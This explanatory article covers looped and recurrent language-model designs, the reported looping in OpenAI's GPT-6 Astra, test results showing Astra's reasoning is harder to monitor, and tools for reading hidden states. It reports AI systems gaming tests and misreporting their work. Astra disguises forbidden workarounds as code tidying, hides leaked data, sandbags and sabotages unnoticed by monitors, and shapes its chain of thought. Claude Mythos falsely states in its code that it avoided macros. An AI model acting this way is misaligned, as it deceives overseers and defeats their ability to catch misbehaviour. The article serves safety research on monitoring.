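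Developers can also make the recurrence coarser. Mozer and colleagues describe models that process a block of tokens in parallel and pass a state to the next block, and they suggest using sentences as the blocks. With blocks of 256 tokens, a 4,096-token text needs 16 passes through the stack, or 960 layer steps instead of 245,760. The opaque depth can still become very large. For a text of 131,072 tokens, or 512 blocks, it would be about 2.6 million steps in the 60-layer example if each block could use the full result of the one before.

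### What it costs to run the finished model

A transformer loses its main advantage when generating text for a user, because every design produces text in order. The transformer also has to store keys and values for all earlier tokens. For the example model, these take up to 258 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens, although many designs shrink this several-fold by sharing keys and values. If every layer used DeltaNet instead, with 64 state matrices of 128 by 128 numbers per layer, the state would take about 126 megabytes regardless of the text's length. Danieli and colleagues measured 35 to 37 tokens a second for their recurrent models and about 27 for Mamba, and the time per token did not grow with the length of the text for any of these models.

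A small state can't store everything. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, recurrent networks whose state was a single list of numbers scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and an improved DeltaNet at retrieving information from a text, and those two designs lagged behind transformers. Developers therefore build hybrids, which keep attention in some layers. If 15 of the example's 60 layers kept attention, the stored keys and values would still occupy up to 64 gigabytes.

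The saving comes from replacing attention, so that saving alone gives developers no reason to hide reasoning. A looped transformer needs more computation per token, and a transformer that feeds back its hidden state but keeps full attention stores as much as it would without the feedback. Those designs are cheaper to run only if they let the model write less or let a smaller model do the same job.

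Reading a prompt raises the same problem as training. A transformer can process 131,072 tokens of documents or code in 60 dependent layer steps, and linear recurrences can process them with a parallel scan. A model with full feedback would need 7.9 million dependent steps to process them exactly. ParaTTT reads prompts with the same few rounds of refinement that it uses in training, and the full-bandwidth transformer can use a few parallel passes. Both shortcuts work only if the model doesn't depend on a long hidden chain of reasoning about what it reads.

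## What did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra change?

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Huginn, Loopie and the other looped models with published designs were research projects, while Astra was about to become OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI's tests then showed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers disagree about whether the loops contributed to this.

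### The report and the reply

According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information described Astra's use of looping as limited, and its chain of thought was likely to stay legible. Kahn presented looping as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. As with other looped models, this can only be true if Astra produces less text or is smaller than it would otherwise be.

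OpenAI's researchers objected more to the alarm about Astra than to the reported facts. Kahn reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would remain legible, which comes close to an official confirmation of looping. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that Astra was moving towards neuralese.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka wrote in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Raschka was replying to people who took the news to mean that Astra hid its chain of thought.

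Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. The data and training section of OpenAI's system card covers reinforcement learning but not the architecture, and the card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no additions about it. In the first weeks, outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on one sentence Pachocki had posted on X.

### What "within a factor of two" rules out

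Pachocki wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) quotes this sentence and critiques it. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the claim with made-up figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra.

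If the claim is right, Astra is no deeper than an ordinary transformer might be by now. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that growth in training compute alone would double depth every three to four years, and GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra. By the equal-depth argument, Astra should then be no harder to monitor than an unlooped model of the same depth.

Nobody can work out the number of loops from the sentence. A model with as many layers as GPT-4 would reach twice GPT-4's depth by running all its layers twice, half of them three times, or a quarter of them five times. A model with half as many layers could get there by running all of them four times. Astral Codex Ten guesses that OpenAI used two to four loops, and other outsiders have guessed three or four.

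The sentence rules out dozens of loops through most of a large stack. Whether it rules out more depends on how OpenAI counts depth. If the depth covers everything the model writes for a task, Astra can't be feeding its hidden state from token to token, because that would exceed twice GPT-4's depth within a few tokens. If the depth covers only the work on one token, other routes remain possible.

Baert gives the example of Huginn, which has an option that lets later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored. A model with this option could stay within a factor of two at every token and still build up a long hidden calculation across the text. Baert has no evidence that OpenAI uses it. One reader replied that if OpenAI did, its public statements would be close to lies.

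Baert also ran an informal test in which a model gets a long list of small calculations on four variables, such as "b = b − d", where later lines use the results of earlier ones. The model has to reply with a single number, and Baert checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. At a 50% success rate, Astra could manage about four times as many steps as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

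Astra could guess some of the final values without doing every step, so Baert wrote two more versions with operations that defeat the simplest shortcuts. All the models did worse on them, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as any other model.

These results come from one person's benchmark, but they point to a weakness in Pachocki's reassurance. A model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can apparently do several times as much serial work without writing out its steps. The small networks in the rotation puzzle had already shown that this ability depends heavily on what a model learns to do with its layers, and limiting depth doesn't limit that learning.

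Pachocki's sentence also describes only OpenAI's current models. It gives no loop counts from Astra's training, so it doesn't show how many loops OpenAI could usefully add later.

### What the monitors missed

Before Astra, OpenAI's published findings were fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI called most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, still described the company's models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

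OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there.

The first finding comes from the tests OpenAI had used in 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In some tests, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of the result, such as whether code cheats its tests.

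The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it had access to the chain of thought alone and when it had access to everything. Much of the decline came from Astra writing less, including more chains that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap disappeared.

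The remaining part is harder to explain by brevity. In one set of health questions, the researchers changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was getting around the rule. OpenAI considers Astra's wording less legible, but doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

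Astra's actions and final answers were easier to judge than Sol's, but only part of that improvement is real. On two of the tests, Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, however, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests before the release. The table combines its results with OpenAI's.

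| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obey an instruction about their wording or content (OpenAI, per cent) | 1.7 | 16.1 | 60.9 |
| Chains that obey such an instruction (AISI, per cent) | – | 48 | 93 |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (AISI, minutes) | – | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Seriously misaligned actions flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | – | 73 | 34 |
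| Simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test (OpenAI, per cent) | – | 2.8 | 9.6 |

The instructions in the first two rows apply to the chain of thought itself. A model might have to reason only in lower-case letters or avoid certain words. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered the question correctly. This control worries safety researchers because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for its own purposes.

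AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. It found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries that outsiders rely on were missing.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitors. It could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Astra also got some sabotage past monitors, although specialised monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of it. In one test, merely telling Astra about a monitor that read only its chain of thought led it to write much less.

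When a hidden task was hard enough to require a chain of thought, Astra couldn't disguise its reasoning, and the monitor always found the task. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks this is too optimistic. Like Korbak and colleagues, he points out that a model could write down only the innocent parts of a harmful plan.

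OpenAI still considered the release justified because, in its view, Astra misbehaves less. The simulated coding tasks in the table support this, since Astra had half as many serious flags as Sol. But OpenAI used a monitor to find those cases, and Mowshowitz objects that several of the card's arguments for Astra's good behaviour depend on reading a chain of thought that has become less informative. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better because it was aware of being tested, though a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

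### Loops, intelligence or something else?

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is also fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on the chain. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only control, but Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and a lead author of the 2025 position paper, attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

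OpenAI's own results suggest one way the loops may have contributed to the decline. The biggest single reason for the decline was that Astra wrote less, and Raschka points out that a model with more passes per token may need fewer written steps. He adds that enlarging an ordinary model would have the same effect, so Astra's shorter chains of thought could be due to looping or to greater size.

The no-CoT time horizon that AISI measured in mathematics grew 8.6-fold from Sol to Astra. Ward and colleagues' figures for open-weight models imply about a sixfold rise when the number of layers doubles, so as a rough estimate, a doubling of depth could in principle explain most of the increase.

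This calculation is not strong evidence. Ward and colleagues' comparison couldn't isolate the effect of depth, and a loop adds no weights. Sol's depth is also unknown, and Pachocki's statement presumably applies to Sol, so Astra may not be much deeper. The calculation can't show that looping caused the jump, but it shows that a factor of two is too large to dismiss.

Mowshowitz thinks that greater intelligence explains much, but not all, of the decline. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. He also notes that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March paper found that such training reduced a model's control. He says OpenAI hasn't considered one possible cause, which is that the pretraining data may now include many accounts of laboratories reading their models' reasoning.

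Redwood Research is more cautious. It says the cause is unclear and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. That evidence is also consistent with the loops having contributed little. OpenAI could narrow this down by training two smaller models that differ only in looping and running the same monitors on both. Without such a comparison, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's confidence is justified.

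If Korbak is right, the outlook for monitoring is arguably worse, because a company can choose to use fewer loops, but no leading developer intends to build less capable models. In his first response to the report, Pachocki had already written that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three days after the release, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz).

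OpenAI warns in the system card that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit.

### Astra and the precedent

Much of the public criticism came before the system card, when people knew little beyond The Information's report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless", and a step in the wrong direction if it meant OpenAI was moving away from chain-of-thought monitoring.

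Pachocki's statement about depth answers much of this. Astra still writes out long reasoning, and a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 is far from one that thinks mainly in hidden states. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI announced additional monitoring of Astra's chain of thought on the day of the report. But the system card then gave critics firmer grounds for concern than the report had, whatever caused the decline.

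Other critics were less worried about Astra than about what might follow. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, called himself extremely concerned but said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. According to Infobae, he feared that if OpenAI took the technique further, it could then massively increase recurrence and destroy monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worries most about scaling that moves nearly all of a model's reasoning out of sight, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

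Even if OpenAI holds back, other companies could follow its example. Several experts told Kahn they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised the same possibility in a reply to Pachocki. Mowshowitz called the technique playing with fire because it endangered a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish. He suggested that regulation might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

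Pachocki applied the argument about precedent to the reporting on Astra. "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting," he wrote, according to TNW (2026). If rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might feel free to do the same. Mowshowitz shares this concern but blames OpenAI for taking the risk in the first place. OpenAI could most reliably correct such a belief by publishing the number of loops and how Astra stores their results. Redwood Research has since proposed that all developers regularly report such details.

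Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo all put their names to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called monitorability a fragile opportunity. The two sides now disagree about whether monitorability can be preserved with a small, fixed amount of looping, and about how much a developer's private assurance should count. Pachocki wrote in his essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required, according to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*.

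It is hard to tell how far the precedent has spread. The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique, according to Mynet, which cites TechCrunch, but this doesn't show that either company has used it. The clearest examples outside OpenAI are models with published designs. Besides Ouro and Loopie, Raschka points to Nanbeige 4.2, which also repeats its transformer layers. Closed models are harder to check. Astral Codex Ten points out that Anthropic could have built an ordinary transformer with 180 layers without anyone outside knowing, and the public learned of Astra's loops only because a journalist reported them.

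## Can hidden recurrent reasoning be read by other means?

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still exists as numbers on the developer's machines. The developer can record the hidden state after every loop, and researchers have built tools that turn some of these states into words. If the tools worked well enough, a model could write less and its developer could still tell what it was doing. So far the tools can show which answer a small recurrent model favours at each step and, on easy arithmetic, much of its working. They do worse when nobody knows in advance what the model should be computing.

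### A word for every loop

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores and applies it to a state from the middle of the network:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, W is the model's output matrix and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a model is working on 2 × 3 + 1 and the lens gives 6 a high probability halfway up the stack, the model has probably worked out the product.

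In an ordinary transformer this is an approximation, because training never required the middle layers to produce states that the output matrix could use. A looped model such as Huginn should be easier to read, because its loop count varied during training and its closing layers had to make a sensible prediction after any number of loops. Researchers can stop the model after five loops and run the closing layers to get the prediction it would have made with that loop count.

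In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used this to follow Huginn through 260 multiple-choice questions. They read the probabilities of the four options after each of 30 loops and averaged over 25 orderings of the options. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm".

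Cui and Ye counted a switch when one answer led for at least three loops and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final one. Switches occurred in 32 per cent of cases, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the others. In 72 per cent of switches, the model dropped the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52 per cent of all switches ended on the right answer. The probabilities kept changing for 54 per cent more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd, and they never settled when no option was right.

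These readings are exact, but they only show which token the model would output if it stopped. Varying the loop count in training encourages the model to keep a provisional answer ready, but not to keep its intermediate computation in a form that the final layers can decode.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had looked for intermediate steps in the same model and found little evidence of them. They gave Huginn sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran it for 16 loops. For 67 problems that it solved, in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, they tracked how high each result ranked among the likely tokens. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen first. Instead, both rose together in the early loops, with the final result ahead. Their order reversed around the sixth loop in most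 examples, which might mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer.

The results also depended on which layer the researchers examined and which tool they used. Huginn's loop has four layers. After the fourth, the logit lens decoded the state as words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the closing layers decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "clarification". Someone using only one tool at one layer could have missed the arithmetic.

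There may have been little hidden reasoning to find in Huginn, which solved only 19 per cent of these simple sums. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it got less than 5 per cent right without written steps, even with 256 loops, and up to 38 per cent with written steps. Failing to find step-by-step reasoning in such a weak model gives little evidence about a model like Astra, which can do far more without written steps.

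### Loops that look idle

Huginn is also unusual in how late its answer tokens settle. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read the top candidate for each token after every loop in eight looped models. In six of them, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens already had their final top candidate after the first loop. In Huginn, 33 per cent did, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90 per cent.

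In those six models, most of the change in the probabilities came after the top token had settled, as later loops widened its lead. Someone watching only the top token would see no change in most loops, although the hidden state was still changing. Much of any text is easy to predict, so the minority of tokens that settle late may be disproportionately important. But how often the top token switches isn't a good sign of hard thinking, since it changed by less than 0.08 switches per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.

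Other tools that work on ordinary transformers don't always work on recurrent models. A Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a hidden state would alter the model's later output, and uses that estimate to translate the state. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and Reid in which this lens failed at the boundaries between loops in Ouro and worked across only about two loops in Huginn.

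A less ambitious method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict one thing, such as whether a piece of reasoning is going well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such probes for Ouro. Those trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth with no measurable loss in performance, while those trained on the first did worse there. The probes also worked on sibling versions of the model without retraining. A developer might therefore be able to use one probe to flag a problem across several loops and releases, but only if someone had anticipated that problem and trained the probe to detect it.

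### Looking for a known solution

Intermediate reasoning is more likely to be found in models that feed back hidden states instead of words, because each hidden step replaces something the model used to write. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested two such models, Coconut and CODI, both built on GPT-2 Small.

The researchers first checked whether the models needed their six hidden steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed them and usually gave the same answer without them. On school maths problems, the models settled on an answer after about half to two-thirds of the steps, so the researchers looked for the working there.

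In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search worked backwards:

1. It started from the answer, 70.
2. It looked for 30 and 40 among the ten likeliest tokens at earlier hidden steps.
3. It looked for the numbers that produce 30 and 40, either at still earlier steps or, in the looser version of the test, in the question itself.

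For problems that the models got right, the looser version found a complete valid solution 93 per cent of the time in Coconut and 71 per cent in CODI. Without the numbers from the question, the rates fell to 65 and 8 per cent. CODI's rate fell further because it mostly doesn't repeat those numbers in its hidden steps. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even the best of five such solutions turned up 7 per cent of the time in Coconut and 2 per cent in CODI. This control is a little too easy to beat, because the numbers in the question barely help the search find a solution to another problem, but the gap is large.

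The method is much less useful to a monitor than these rates suggest, because it needs the right solution in advance. When the models got a problem wrong, the search found a correct solution in 36 per cent of cases for Coconut and 24 per cent for CODI, but it didn't show which steps had led to the wrong answer. The rates also fell as problems got longer. For Coconut, the search succeeded on 99 per cent of correctly solved two-step problems and 38 per cent of five-step ones, though the second figure is based on only 13 problems. Some failures came from the method itself, which couldn't detect valid shortcuts missing from its list of solutions and handled decimals and numbers longer than one token poorly.

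Finding a number in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out about the logit lens. To test that, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the answer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) does this with pairs of puzzles about following links through a network. The puzzles in each pair differ in where two links lead, and a hidden state from one run is moved into the other. If a model follows the chain link by link, a difference near the start should affect the answer from an early step, and one near the end only from a later step. Only one of the three variants tested strongly fitted this pattern. Experiments like this give better evidence than the logit lens's list of likely words, but researchers have to design a matched pair for each kind of task.

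### What DiffusionGemma's drafts show

Google DeepMind's study of DiffusionGemma comes closest to a full audit of a model that passes hidden information between steps. Engels and colleagues ask separately whether people can read the information that passes from one draft to the next and whether they can reconstruct how the model used it to reach its output.

The researchers have good evidence on readability, because the model works just as well with only the few most likely tokens at each position. They ran 800 prompts from real conversations and sorted every token with a probability above 3 per cent into categories. Even in the first rounds, more than 85 per cent of these tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it. When the researchers sorted the eight most likely tokens at each position instead, many fitted no category, especially in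 later rounds. Most of these were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried reasoning.

Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's monitorability tests, and monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's text as with that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought, which would normally make monitoring harder. But its answers spanned many 256-token passages, and between passages it works like an ordinary model, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a single passage.

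It is harder to work out how the model uses the drafts. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer first, the model wrote 9 in an early draft. It then filled in its explanation further down the page and went back to change the answer to 8, so the finished text looks as if the model had settled on 8 before explaining it.

In another test, the model continued a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but had to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 did not appear in the finished text.

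The researchers don't know how often the model does such things or what triggers them. They saw it hold two versions of a sentence at once, but only to settle the spacing, and found no convincing case of it holding two sentences with different meanings. They also struggled to make the logit lens work on the layers within a round. A monitor could read the predictions from every round, but this would make its prompts much longer and more expensive.

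### From single words to sentences

A hidden state can hold more than a few likely words convey. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it.
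2. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
3. The training algorithm compares the result with the original state and adjusts both copies to bring the two closer.

The score is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original state, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average state and E an average over many texts. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the hidden states.

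A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers now start by training both copies on ordinary summaries. To test for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

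They also tested whether the descriptions match what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a rhyme about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written it. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

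The descriptions still contain many false statements, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text, and further training didn't make these errors rarer. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was given, not claims about its reasoning.

An auditing test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some idea of how useful the descriptions are. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 per cent without them. Descriptions from a layer just below the middle of the network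 mentioned the scoring system, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only some of the odd habits it had caused.

Each description covers one state at one layer. To follow recurrent reasoning, a reader would also need to know how each state led to the next, which the method can't show. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of computation. Each is about 500 tokens long, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing one state for each of 1,000 hidden steps would take about half a million tokens.

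### Could these tools replace the text?

The most detailed evidence that hidden reasoning can be read comes from small models on easy problems. The looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied have at most 3.5 billion weights, and Coconut's steps were already harder to find in five-step problems. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) provides some evidence from an ordinary model with 70 billion weights, which was trained to write its reasoning in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The logit lens recovered English words from its middle layers. But that model had learned to reason in English before it learned the cipher, and long reinforcement learning on hidden states could produce steps with no English equivalent.

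Training could also make the tools unreliable. If a developer rewarded a model for hidden states that looked harmless to a reading tool, the model might learn to produce such states and keep the harmful behaviour, as happened when OpenAI penalised passages such as "Let's hack". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, raises this concern. Developers can reduce the risk by using the tools only to investigate. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions showed that it had assumed from the start that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which a developer can correct without rewarding the model for how its hidden states look.

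Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that a chain of thought is imperfect evidence too. Models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer, and even ordinary transformers do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's descriptions suggested that, on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, though it almost never wrote this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's text never mentioned.

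In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, however, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its text than in the descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. On this evidence, the tools are more useful alongside a chain of thought than as a replacement for it.

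A written token also has an advantage over a description of a hidden state, because the model's next pass takes that token as input. A reader may misunderstand the token, but has seen everything that returned to the first layer by that route. A model that feeds back its hidden state uses the whole state, including whatever the description leaves out.

The DiffusionGemma experiment avoided this problem by making the model run on the readable part alone. A developer could try the same with a recurrent model, replacing each hidden state with one rebuilt from its description and checking whether the model could still do hard tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar replacement at a single token, using the edited description of the rhyme. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently switched from the rabbit to the mouse, but Opus 4.6, the larger and newer model, didn't change its rhyme.

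## What else slows adoption, and could developers agree to hold back?

Besides training costs, developers have kept written reasoning because they use the text. They read it to find faults, train other models on it and show customers summaries of it. If models reasoned in hidden states, developers would have to find other ways to do much of this. They would probably do so if the gain in ability were large enough. Readable reasoning would then survive only if developers chose to protect it, and a developer that did so alone could fall behind its rivals.

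### What the text is useful for

Suppose a coding agent gives up halfway through a task. Its action log shows only that it ran a search and stopped. Its chain of thought might show that the search tool returned an error and that the agent wrongly concluded the code it needed didn't exist. The engineer would then know to repair the tool instead of retraining the model. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar use in testing, where a model can fail because of a bug in the test software or pass because it remembers the answer. Reading the model's reasoning helps the developer notice either problem. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought also helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

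Other models use the text too. Monitors read it, and developers train new models on reasoning that older ones wrote. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to apply safety rules, depends on such written examples. Any language model can read a paragraph another wrote, but a hidden state of 8,192 numbers doesn't fit a model that uses 5,280. Even two models with hidden states of the same size usually encode information in them differently.

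Customers often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, but even a summary can show that the model misunderstood the request. The researcher nostalgebraist has described switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task because its interface made it easier to write effective prompts, although it wasn't the smarter model. A latent model could write an explanation for the customer afterwards, but there would be no guarantee that the explanation matched what the model had done.

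### Why a better alternative might still lose

The researcher James Chua has argued that natural language is a strong local optimum for AI reasoning. A design is a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design might be better.

Pretraining data contains huge numbers of worked solutions in words, and developers generate more with other models. Nobody has a comparable collection of hidden states, and even Coconut had to learn from written solutions first.

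A useful model also has to produce essays, emails and code at the end of its reasoning. It would have to translate any hidden concepts that were far from human ones into text, and it would gain less from reasoning without words if its concepts were close to human ones.

Writing out a token also removes small errors. Suppose noise in the hidden state lowers the probability of "408" from 0.95 to 0.90. If the model still writes 408, the first layer of the next pass receives the same embedding as it would have without the noise. A design that feeds back the hidden state passes on the noise, which may grow over hundreds of steps.

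These advantages make switching expensive, but a developer pays most of that expense only once. If new training methods, monitors and debugging tools cost $1 billion, and the company spent $20 billion a year running its models, a latent design that did the same work for 10 per cent less would pay for the change in six months. A model might be worth far more if it could solve problems that written reasoning cannot.

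Developers have also rebuilt their methods before, when long chains of thought required new training methods and software. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that they adopted written reasoning purely to make models more capable. They could abandon it for the same reason.

These practical uses also give developers a commercial reason to keep some text, but much less reason to make sure that it is complete. A design like Coconut's, which replaces the text, would take away the engineer's debugging notes and the customer's summary. The full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds back its hidden state while it writes, would leave both in place. Its text might omit part of the reasoning, but an engineer looking for a broken tool could still find it useful.

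### What have developers promised?

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, with a note that the views are their own and not necessarily their employers'. The paper's recommendations are also mild. Developers should test monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. A developer with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought might consider whether to go ahead, and should record the decision in the system card if it releases the model.

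OpenAI has gone further by making commitments as a company. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as writing that the company had worked to preserve CoT monitoring since its first reasoning models, and that strengthening it was "a core goal of our current research program". OpenAI has also promised to limit any further decline in monitorability, and Pachocki has pledged to withhold scaling if needed.

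None of these statements sets a maximum depth or number of loops, or rules out feeding back hidden states. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4's depth comes closest, but it doesn't bind OpenAI in designing its next model.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both voiced concern about monitorability, but their statements don't show whether either company has a policy that would stop it from adopting a recurrent design.

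Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought exactly as it is now could rule out some forms of process supervision, in which developers score the reasoning as well as the answer. Those forms might make models substantially safer. But this objection applies mainly to promises about training, because a developer could promise not to feed back hidden states and still experiment with scoring the text.

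### The cost of holding back alone

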